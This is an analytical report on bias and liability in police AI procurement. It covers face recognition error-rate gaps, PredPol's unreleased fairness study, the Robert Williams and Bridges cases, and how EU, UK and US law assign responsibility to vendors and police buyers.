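People do not reliably treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Police forces get little such feedback because they buy these systems only every few years and rarely hear from people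 the software wrongly matched.

The most serious failure is that Milgrom's θ measures quality to the buyer, while false matches mainly harm people outside the contract. A police force might assume the worst about a vendor's gap and still order the system. It might even prefer a system that returns more candidates, as British forces preferred the looser threshold. Better disclosure cannot fix that unless it reaches someone who can object, such as a regulator, a court or the public.

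The vendor's choice can be put in figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a £5 million contract is at stake and disclosing a gap brings a 30% chance of losing it. Disclosure then costs the vendor £1.5 million in expectation. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being caught and paying a £4 million penalty, an expected cost of £0.4 million. A vendor that cares only about money keeps quiet. In general, disclosure pays when

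chance of detection × cost if caught > chance of losing the contract through disclosure × value of the contract.

With these figures, the chance of detection would have to exceed 37.5%. Changing the assumptions moves that point considerably:

| Invented case | Expected cost of disclosure | Cost if caught | Disclosure pays if the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £1.5m | £4m | 37.5% |
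| The vendor also loses the contract if caught | £1.5m | £9m | 16.7% |
| The vendor discloses with a repair, and the risk of losing the sale falls to 10% | £0.5m | £4m | 12.5% |

If the detection rate stayed at 10%, the penalty alone would have to exceed £15 million. Buyers can change vendors' incentives more easily by testing products themselves, or by favouring vendors that report a gap and offer a repair over those that report nothing. The drone company's experience suggests this can work.

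The example leaves out honesty, reputation and the vendor's hope of selling to the same customer again, all of which favour disclosure. It also assumes that the vendor has measured the gap. If vendors were penalised only for hiding a gap they knew about, their cheapest option would be not to test, so a rule that punishes concealment needs to come with a duty to test.

### PredPol and the fairer forecast

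PredPol's founders ran a test and published the result where police were unlikely to see it. The company's software forecast when and where crimes would occur, using the time, place and type of past crimes. For each police shift, it marked squares of 500 by 500 feet on a map and advised officers to spend any free time during the shift there. The dispute was about how much patrol different groups received, which differs from a gap in error rates because unequal patrols could in principle reflect unequal crime.

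In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues tested a forecasting model on crime records from Indianapolis. Two of the five researchers, George Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol and sat on its board. The team fitted the model to crimes from 2012, used it to choose 50 squares to patrol each day in 2013, and counted who lived in them. Per head, Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much.

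The researchers also built a fairer variant. The ordinary model chooses the settings that best fit past crimes. The variant instead maximises

fit to past crimes − χ × *F*,

where *F* adds up the squared differences between groups in patrol per resident, and χ determines how heavily those differences count. With a large χ, patrols became nearly equal, although Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35% more than white residents in the forecasts for burglary and aggravated assault.

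Making the model fairer made its forecasts less accurate. The study measured accuracy as the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares, divided by the share of the city's area those squares covered, so random squares would score 1. The ordinary model's scores were 30 to 250% higher than the fairer one's. But the fairer one still scored from 6 to more than 15, compared with less than 3 for human analysts in an earlier trial.

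PredPol could have set χ to any value between no equality and full equality. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, used a different method and also expected full equality to greatly reduce accuracy. He suggested that a police department could at least promise that its forecasts would not make existing disparities worse.

PredPol changed nothing and did not give the study to its police customers. *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, quotes PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, on both decisions. He said the fairer version would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates", and that the company had not passed on the study because it was academic work "conducted independently of PredPol".

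Mohler and colleagues warned that if minority neighbourhoods suffered more crime, equal patrols would take police away from victims who needed them. If the recorded difference came instead from biased arrests, the fairer version would be better. Their study did not settle which was true in Indianapolis, and the answer may vary between cities and crimes. This uncertainty is a good reason not to force the fairer version on every customer, but it does not explain why PredPol never offered it to them.

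The claim of independence is weaker, because two founders who sat on PredPol's board knew the results and the company could have sent the published paper to its customers. Instead, it told the public that leaving race out of the software's data "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive policing models.

The Markup and Gizmodo later found real PredPol forecasts on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, made for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021. The more Black and Latino residents an area had, the more crimes the software tended to predict there. The Markup (2021), which explains the method in detail, reports that in 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in four places and most Latino residents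 in seven.

PredPol objected that the reporters had used files "found on the internet" and that the data was incomplete and contained errors, including forecasts from after some contracts had ended. The reporters had already removed those forecasts. MacDonald also said the forecasts were based on crimes that victims had reported. But experts and police said the data also included reports initiated by police, and federal surveys show that white victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims.

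The investigation did not show that the forecasts led to more arrests. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Most agencies refused to release data on how officers responded, so nobody knows how much the forecasts changed policing.

In 2023, The Markup compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield with crimes reported there and found that fewer than 1% were right. This is consistent with the high accuracy scores in Indianapolis, because crime in any one small square is rare. If a random square had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a burglary during a shift, a system with a score of 10 would choose squares with a 1 in 200 chance, and 99.5% of its forecasts would still be wrong. But the Plainfield result makes PredPol's refusal harder to defend, because if few forecasts come true, a city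 might lose little protection by accepting a less accurate but more equal version.

PredPol's customers gave it little reason to offer a fairer version. Only 13 of the 38 agencies answered the reporters' questions, and only the deputy police chief of Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the demographic differences, calling them "policing bias-by-proxy". Several departments that dropped the software said it was not useful or that they could not judge whether it worked. A vendor could build fairness into a commercial product, since a competitor, HunchLab, tried to even out forecasts between neighbourhoods. There is no evidence that this won HunchLab customers. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, announced that it would close at the end of 2023.

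### Why buyers stay with a biased system

A buyer that learns of a gap after signing may find it expensive to leave. It has to retrain staff, connect a new system to its records and perhaps pay two vendors at once. Johnson and colleagues heard from officials who could not easily turn off AI features that vendors had added to software their cities depended on. One city had trouble reaching a vendor and then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Some buyers also keep paying out of inertia. Of the 38 agencies, 15 were still PredPol customers when The Markup and Gizmodo published their findings, and two of those said they were paying for software they no longer used.

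Secrecy makes it harder for a buyer to know whether leaving a vendor is worth the cost. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their algorithms, such as the data used to train them. Secrecy also keeps information from people who might challenge the system. A sheriff's office in Louisiana would not confirm to The Markup and Gizmodo that it used PredPol. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the two outlets that its members do not learn when crime prediction software leads to charges.

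When a buyer asks about a gap, a vendor that resells another company's model can say that only the developer knows. The developer has no contract with the buyer and may not know how the police use its model. A buyer can avoid this by requiring the vendor to get test results from the developer before bidding, when the vendor has the most reason to ask for them.

Even a buyer with good information may listen most to the people who use the system every day. Detectives see the leads that software produces and the cases it helps to solve. They see much less of the harm a false match does to the woman it wrongly identifies, so when the contract is up for renewal, they will tend to favour the system that returns more names. Officials who don't depend on the leads should therefore assess the system's bias separately.

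### The purchasing rules

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general purchasing rule that sets a maximum error-rate gap. The Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's requirements for buying AI that affects rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued two replacements in April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects, including on civil rights, and monitor it afterwards, though senior officials can grant waivers. Memorandum M-25-22 extends these requirements to purchasing and tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.

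Another memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, sets "unbiased AI" principles for federal purchases of large language models. "Unbiased" here means giving truthful and ideologically neutral answers, so the principles do not address a face search system that confuses Black women with one another. None of the three memoranda binds a city police department that buys with its own money.

In the United Kingdom, the Procurement Act 2023 has governed most new public purchases outside Scotland since February 2025. Under the Act, buyers may require test results by group but don't have to. For contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer must normally set at least three performance indicators and check them every year, but none has to concern bias. The public sector equality duty adds some obligation, since it applies to purchases too. In its 2020 ruling against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal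 held that a manufacturer's wish for commercial confidentiality did not release the force from that duty. But until Parliament passes the Home Office's planned law on bias testing, each buyer decides how large a gap between groups to accept.

Governments may also penalize a vendor for setting its own conditions. In a dispute that was not about bias, the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where the government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

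A face recognition vendor that kept control of a minimum threshold, or the right to suspend its service, would have similar influence over police work. A police force could not impose the Pentagon's penalty, but it could buy from a competitor that didn't ask for such control.

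## Who is responsible when the seller and the buyer both know

A vendor that tells a police force about an error-rate gap gives each of them an excuse. The vendor can say that the force knew about the gap when it bought the system, and the force can say that it trusted the company that built it. Under the moral argument for a seller's duty, both excuses are weak. Courts ask narrower questions: whether the law gave this party a duty, whether the party broke it, and what remedy the injured person can get. Knowledge of the gap affects the answers. In parts of American law, telling the buyer everything reduces the vendor's legal risk without helping the person wrongly matched.

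### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is to blame for a bad one. Thompson proposed judging each person by whether they contributed to the result and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the two usual answers because blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole organisation lets each member off lightly.

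By that test, a known gap makes blame easier to assign, because neither the vendor nor the buyer can plead ignorance. Telling the buyer about the gap does not shift the vendor's responsibility to the buyer. If someone lends a ladder he knows is cracked, and the borrower, who also knows, sends a worker up it, both can be fully to blame for the worker's fall.

In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to software and described three more barriers. People treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Measuring the gap leaves the other barriers in place but weakens the excuse about bugs, because a bug excuses its maker mainly when it comes as a surprise.

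AI systems involve even more people, because engineers assemble them from parts that others made. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many thought that someone earlier or later in the chain should answer the questions in ethics guidelines. As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the finding, people take responsibility only for the parts they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. For example, an engineer who improves a face-matching model may never ask what threshold the police will use, and the model's performance on Black women may not come up for an engineer designing the search screen.

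*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find out who could repair it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when several firms' components work together. It would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers a share of the responsibility based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This approach is close to Thompson's test and suits cases where the gap is known.

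*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic. It identifies nine kinds of condition under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, including responsibility spread across organisations and untraceable causes. These obstacles are real when an error is unexpected, but much smaller when a company or ministry has a dated test report showing the gap, as the Home Office did from 2022.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

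Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit in January 2020 involved at least six organisations. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the police began with a blurry picture of a man who had stolen several watches from a Shinola store in 2018.

In *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020), Kashmir Hill traced where the software came from. DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, had supplied Michigan's face search system for $5.5 million. It had not written the algorithms, which came from NEC of Japan and Rank One Computing of Colorado. NIST included algorithms from both developers in its 2019 study. DataWorks ran informal checks using low-quality pictures of people it knew were in a database, but it did not formally measure accuracy or bias.

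At least one developer had good reason to know such gaps existed. Brendan Klare, then Rank One's chief executive, had led the 2012 study *Face Recognition Performance*, which found that several algorithms, three of them commercial, were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. That doesn't show he knew how large the gap was in the product Michigan used. NIST published its results in December 2019, after the search that produced Williams's name and a few weeks before his arrest.

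An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran the search for Detroit in March 2019. Hill reported in *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests* (2024) that it returned 243 candidates and that an old driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth. The examiner chose him. Detroit police then put his picture in a line-up with five others and showed it to a witness who had only watched the security footage. In remarks quoted by The Hub News, Williams called the line-up rigged because his was the only photograph in it that the software had picked for resembling the thief. He recalled that when he held the security picture beside his face in the interview room, a detective said the computer must have got it wrong.

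Blaming the computer was unfair, since it had ranked eight other photographs above Williams's. One false match cannot show that a difference in error rates between groups caused this arrest, because software that always returns a list of candidates will produce innocent ones for every group. Whatever the algorithm's faults, a detective could have prevented the arrest by checking where Williams was on the day of the theft. But the vendor had supplied a system that gave an examiner 243 candidates, and it had not measured which people the system tended to misidentify.

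Williams sued the detective, the city and its police chief, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. He did not sue DataWorks, either developer or the state police. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a promise to change its rules. MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* gives the main terms. Officers may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition match alone, or put them in a line-up without other reliable evidence. The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which its officers used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

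The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) says the rules are meant to prevent wrongful arrests, especially of Black people. They do this by changing what detectives do with a match, and none of the main terms requires a better algorithm.

Suing the vendor, DataWorks, would have been difficult. Williams alleged a breach of the Fourth Amendment, which restrains government, and a company that only supplies software does not usually count as government. Under state product liability law, he would have had to show that a defect caused the arrest, and DataWorks could have argued that the police's failure to investigate was the real cause.

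Proof that the police knew about the bias could have helped him more against the city. The Supreme Court held in City of Canton v. Harris (1989) that a city is liable for poor training only if it was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. A police department that knows about NIST's results and still gives detectives no rules about matches is closer to meeting that standard than one that doesn't know about the results. The settlement ended the case before a court could decide whether the city had met it.

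### Britain: a duty to find out

British law puts the main burden on the buyer and the user. In the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the campaigner Edward Bridges challenged live face recognition cameras that had twice been used near him in Cardiff. One of his complaints was that South Wales Police had never considered whether NEC's software, NeoFace Watch, made more mistakes about women and ethnic minorities. A lower court had rejected this complaint, reasoning that the force had no particular reason to suspect a problem when it began its trial of the technology in 2017.

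The Court of Appeal thought this was the wrong way round. The public sector equality duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking things they ought to consider, so an authority that lacks the relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it. The duty lasts as long as the policy does, applies to trials, and cannot be delegated.

South Wales Police said in its defence that an officer checked every match. The court answered that people also make mistakes in identifying faces, and that the check did not show the force whether its software was biased. The force also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the false alerts, 124 were for men and 84 for women, and the officer saw no sign of bias.

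The court rejected the review because the officer did not know how many people of each group had walked past the cameras. The figure he needed was

false alert rate = false alerts ÷ people scanned who were not on the watchlist.

Suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 such men and 50,000 such women. The false alert rate would then have been 0.12% for men and 0.17% for women. If they had scanned 50,000 men and 100,000 women instead, it would have been 0.25% for men and 0.08% for women. The same alerts are therefore compatible with bias in either direction. The force could not have worked out from its own records which way the software was biased, if at all, because it deleted the faces that did not match, but it could have tested the software separately.

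NEC's evidence did not help the force either. An employee said that the training data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges and had worked with Klare on the 2012 study, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not decide which of them was right about the software, but either way, NEC's secrecy, though understandable, did not excuse the force.

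The ruling was an advance for people outside the contract. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm for discrimination, and they welcome the court's guidance. Bridges could not have tested NeoFace Watch himself, and he won on this point without proving that it was biased. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence of bias.

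But the ruling gives less guidance on a gap that everyone already knows about. The equality duty governs how an authority decides, and once the authority has rigorously considered equality, it may choose how much weight to give it. A force that commissions a test, finds a large gap, records its reasons and carries on may comply with the duty, while one that never looked is in breach. When police chiefs went back to the looser threshold in 2024, their compliance under *Bridges* would have depended on how carefully they considered the people it exposed to false matches.

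Knowledge matters more under other parts of the Equality Act 2010. Public bodies may not discriminate indirectly, by applying a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless they can justify the practice as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. A police force that knew of a stricter threshold or a better algorithm would find its practice harder to justify. An arrested person can also sue for false imprisonment, and an officer who knows that a system often confuses Black women with one another has weaker grounds for suspecting a Black woman on a match alone.

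The equality duty does not bind a vendor that only supplies software. Section 112 of the Act might, since it forbids knowingly helping someone else discriminate unlawfully. But a claimant would probably have to prove that the vendor knew the police were discriminating, not just that it knew its algorithm had a gap. A vendor could also rely on a police force's assurance that its use of the software was lawful, if doing so was reasonable.

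The court declared that the force had broken the law, but Bridges received no money, and the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Order* (2020) records that each side had agreed to pay its own costs. NEC was not a defendant. The judges hoped every force planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to check it for bias, but Essex Police trusted its supplier's claims, which suggests that a declaration against one force does not reliably change what others do.

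### The European Union: duties triggered by knowledge

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest rules on what a vendor must do once it learns of a problem. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and many of the risk scores that police and courts use. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the body that uses it.

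Under *Article 20* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. A vendor could not easily plead ignorance of poor results in a public NIST test, so the "reason to think" threshold matters here.

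Deployers have a matching duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a police force with reason to think a system presents such a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator. In 2022 such rules could have obliged the Home Office to share its test results. However, the article exempts sensitive operational data held by police, and a force that reads this exemption broadly could withhold the details a vendor needs to understand a false match.

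The Act sets no maximum gap in performance between groups. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider to state its system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may endanger fundamental rights, but it requires performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Stating it seems appropriate for any face search system sold to police. A vendor that disclosed a gap could still argue that its system met the Act's requirements and needed no correction. The effect of these duties will depend on technical standards and on whether regulators are willing to treat a large gap as a breach.

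The EU has also postponed these duties. The high-risk rules for biometric and police systems were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore keep using an old algorithm with a known gap for more than three years without these duties.

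The same amendments deal with the problem of many hands more directly than before. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system becomes the provider, and the original provider must now tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". A firm that supplies only a component, as NEC and Rank One did for DataWorks, must agree in writing what information it will hand over. A firm that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a developer that clearly forbids others to turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to cooperate with anyone who does so anyway.

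The AI Act's fines do not compensate anyone. A person who wants damages from a vendor may be able to use *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

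Several features of the directive favour someone wrongly arrested after a false match. A vendor cannot escape liability by telling the police about the gap, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a careless detective, also contributed to the harm. Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products* explains that courts may in some circumstances presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, and that several liable firms are jointly liable. Knowledge is mainly relevant to one defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product. That defence would be difficult to argue for false matches after NIST published its tests.

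The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A woman who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after a wrongful arrest might have a claim against the vendor, but one who is only held overnight and suffers damage to her reputation would have to rely on other laws. Under the directive, an older product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. Idemia's results would therefore be useful evidence against a rival with a large gap, but would not be enough on their own to prove the rival's product defective.

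Neither law covers what Cognitec or Idemia sells to the Home Office for use in Britain, although both companies are based in the EU.

### The United States: when knowledge protects the seller

American law once let the federal government act against uneven harm without proving that anyone intended it. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it burdens one group more and lacks a sufficient justification. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which makes it national policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" (quoted in Chang, 2026). The order also told agencies to give enforcement low priority. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for bodies that receive federal money, including many police departments.

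The repeal matters because the Supreme Court had decided in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that only the government could enforce those rules, and the government has now stopped. A claim under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires proof that officials intended to discriminate. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the court held that officials must have acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If a police chief knows that a system misidentifies Black women more often but uses it anyway because it finds suspects, a claim against the chief would probably fail. Some states offer more protection, such as Illinois, where people can sue state and local bodies over practices with a discriminatory effect.

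Vendors to the federal government have a further defence. Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea. Its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water, and his father sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

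The court added the duty to warn so suppliers would have no reason to hide risks. A vendor that concealed a gap from a federal agency would lose the defence. But if the agency already knew, or the vendor told it, the vendor could keep the defence even though the person harmed knew nothing. This rule makes some sense for a helicopter, where the government may accept a danger in exchange for a military advantage. It is harder to justify for a face search, which puts members of the public at risk.

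The *Boyle* defence arose from cases about military equipment, and courts disagree about how far it extends to civilian goods. Most vendors of police face recognition probably could not rely on it, because an agency that buys standard software has usually not approved the algorithm's precise design, and a city police department is not part of the federal government. A vendor that built a system to a federal agency's specifications might be able to.

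Two lawsuits have tried to hold vendors directly liable. In Cahoo v. SAS, Michigan residents accused of unemployment benefit fraud by a computer system sued officials and the companies that had helped build it, arguing that the companies had acted as part of the state. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of the system's automated fraud findings, it found that 93% were wrong. In 2018 a district court let constitutional claims against the vendors proceed, and the following year an appeals court refused to dismiss those against officials. But in 2023 the appeals court upheld judgment for the remaining defendants. In a separate case, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to people it had wrongly accused, so the buyer again bore the cost.

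Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argue in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts should hold vendors to constitutional standards when their systems perform core government functions. Otherwise, they warn, officials can say they did not understand the software, and vendors can say they are not the government. The argument is strongest for software that makes the decision itself, as Michigan's did, and weaker for a face search, because an officer is supposed to investigate afterward.

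The other suit, Mobley v. Workday, concerns private hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that screening software from Workday unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains the judge's reasoning that Workday could still be covered by discrimination law as the employers' agent if they handed part of their hiring decisions to its software.

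The case has continued despite the change in federal policy because job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims themselves. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed it to proceed as a collective action over age discrimination, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Workday then argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. On 22 June 2026, the court rejected most of the company's latest challenges, according to FMG Law. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

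Mobley does not have to prove that Workday knew of a disparity or intended one, so the case would be a promising model for people harmed by police software if a similar law covered them. But the ruling depends on employment statutes that apply to an employer's agents, and no federal statute gives someone wrongly matched in a police search an equivalent claim against the vendor.

### False claims and concealed defects

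A vendor may face more legal risk for what it says about a gap in error rates than for the gap itself. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused IntelliVision of falsely advertising its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC said the company lacked evidence for the claim and that the software's error rates varied by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people.

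The FTC's final order of January 2025 forbids the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how it performs for different groups, and requires it to support such claims with proper testing. The order imposed no fine. The FTC does not need to prove that a company knew its advertising was false, so a vendor cannot protect itself by avoiding tests and then claiming its software is unbiased. PredPol's assurance about civil rights looks risky by the same standard. A vendor that publishes its true error rates does not break this rule, however large the gap between groups.

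Large payments are more likely under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly cheat the federal government. A company can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can keep part of the money. The law treats a company as knowing if it is aware of the truth, deliberately avoids it or recklessly disregards it. Two settlements show how the law applies to defects in goods for public bodies, although neither involved bias and neither company admitted liability.

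Cisco sold video surveillance software to federal agencies and states. In 2008 James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco partner in Denmark, warned the company that an intruder could use a flaw in the software to take control of a surveillance system. Cisco kept selling the software. It advised customers to upgrade in 2013 and stopped selling the old version by September 2014. In 2019 it paid $8.6 million to settle Glenn's lawsuit, even though nobody had shown that an intruder had used the flaw.

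The second case was against a company further up the supply chain, the Japanese manufacturer Toyobo. It made the fibre Zylon, which other companies wove into bulletproof vests for police. The US government alleged that Toyobo knew the fibre weakened quickly in ordinary heat and humidity, published misleading data about it, and encouraged vest makers to keep using it after one of them had recalled some vests. In 2005, government tests found that more than half of the used vests could not stop the bullets they were certified to stop. Toyobo paid $66 million in 2018. An algorithm developer that gave a reseller misleading test results, knowing that federal money would pay for the product, would be in a similar position.

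A concealed error-rate gap could fit this pattern. Suppose a federal agency's tender sets a maximum false match rate for every demographic group, and a vendor certifies that its system complies while knowing that it exceeds the maximum for Black women. If the agency pays $5 million for software that it would have valued at $4 million had it known, it loses $1 million, and the vendor could owe $3 million plus penalties. The law could also cover a city police department that bought the system with a federal grant. But if the agency asks only for overall accuracy and the vendor answers truthfully, a false claim is much harder to identify. Much of what this law can punish therefore depends on the buyer's purchasing rules.

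Disclosure would usually defeat such a case, because a vendor that reported the gap has not deceived the buyer. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it mattered to the decision to pay. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim despite actually knowing that the seller broke a requirement, its payment is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. If the British police chiefs had been a US federal agency, their return to the looser threshold would have been strong evidence for the vendor.

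This follows from the law's purpose of protecting public money. Even when a claim succeeds, the money goes to the government and the whistleblower, not to the woman the software misidentified, and the amount does not depend on what happened to her. The threat of triple damages still helps her indirectly, because it gives vendors a reason to tell buyers the truth, and a truthful record could support her own claim against the police.

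### Where no one is answerable

When the seller and the buyer both know that a system is biased, laws against deception no longer apply, and the injured person needs a law that makes the harm itself unlawful. The EU's product directive is the best example, but it covers only the injuries it lists. Elsewhere, she usually has to show that the police acted unlawfully towards her. She may have no claim against anyone if officers question her politely after a false match and let her go, or if they arrest her with enough other evidence to justify suspicion.

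The law leaves three clear gaps. In the United States, no one is liable under federal law just because police knowingly use software that makes more mistakes about one race, unless someone can prove a discriminatory purpose. In Britain, a force that has properly considered a difference in accuracy may satisfy the equality duty, which does not apply to the vendor. In the EU, the AI Act's duties to correct, suspend and report do not yet apply. In all three places, people who never find out that their pictures appeared in a candidate list have no practical remedy.

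In the cases described here, public bodies paid for harm to individuals. Some companies also paid, but over allegations that they had deceived public bodies. No face recognition vendor in these cases was made to compensate someone its software had wrongly matched.

| Party | Main duty | Effect of knowing about the gap | Who has paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| British police force or ministry | Find out about possible bias and consider it | Ignorance is no excuse, but an informed force may decide to continue | South Wales Police lost in court but paid no damages |
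| British vendor | Not to help knowingly with unlawful discrimination | Essential to a claim, and probably not enough alone | Nobody in these cases |
| EU vendor | Correct or withdraw a system that breaks the AI Act, from December 2027; compensate certain injuries from defective products | Triggers the duty to act; warning the buyer does not excuse a defect | Nobody yet under the new rules |
| EU police force | Suspend a risky system and report it, from December 2027 | Triggers the duty | Nobody yet |
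| US city or state | Respect constitutional rights, including the right not to face arrest without good grounds | Can help prove deliberate indifference, but does not prove discriminatory purpose | Detroit, $300,000; Michigan, $20 million over false fraud findings |
| US vendor, towards the person harmed | Depends on state product law, or on employment law in hiring | Warning a federal buyer may preserve the *Boyle* defence | Nobody yet in Mobley; no court ordered the vendors in Cahoo to pay |
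| US vendor, towards the government and customers | Not to make false claims | Concealment creates liability and disclosure usually removes it | Cisco, $8.6 million; Toyobo, $66 million; IntelliVision received an order but no fine |
| Developer behind a reseller | In the EU, share information about the system's limits, from December 2027 | Known failures must reach a company that takes over as provider | Toyobo, for fibre in vests; no algorithm developer in these cases |

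## Whether public criticism changes what vendors do

Because the law rarely holds a vendor liable for a false match, critics have relied mostly on publicity. They test a product, name its maker and hope the embarrassment leads to change. If this works, the vendor might improve the product or stop selling it to some buyers, or the police might run fewer searches. One of these outcomes can happen without the others. A vendor can fix its software and then sell more of it, and a police force that loses one supplier can look for another.

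### The Gender Shades audit

The best evidence that criticism improves products comes from software that classifies faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three such services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on standard tests. A product could have scored well on those tests while often failing on darker faces, because about 80% of the people in one widely used collection of photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin.

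The researchers therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose typical skin tones differed widely. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each service, as any paying software developer could have done.

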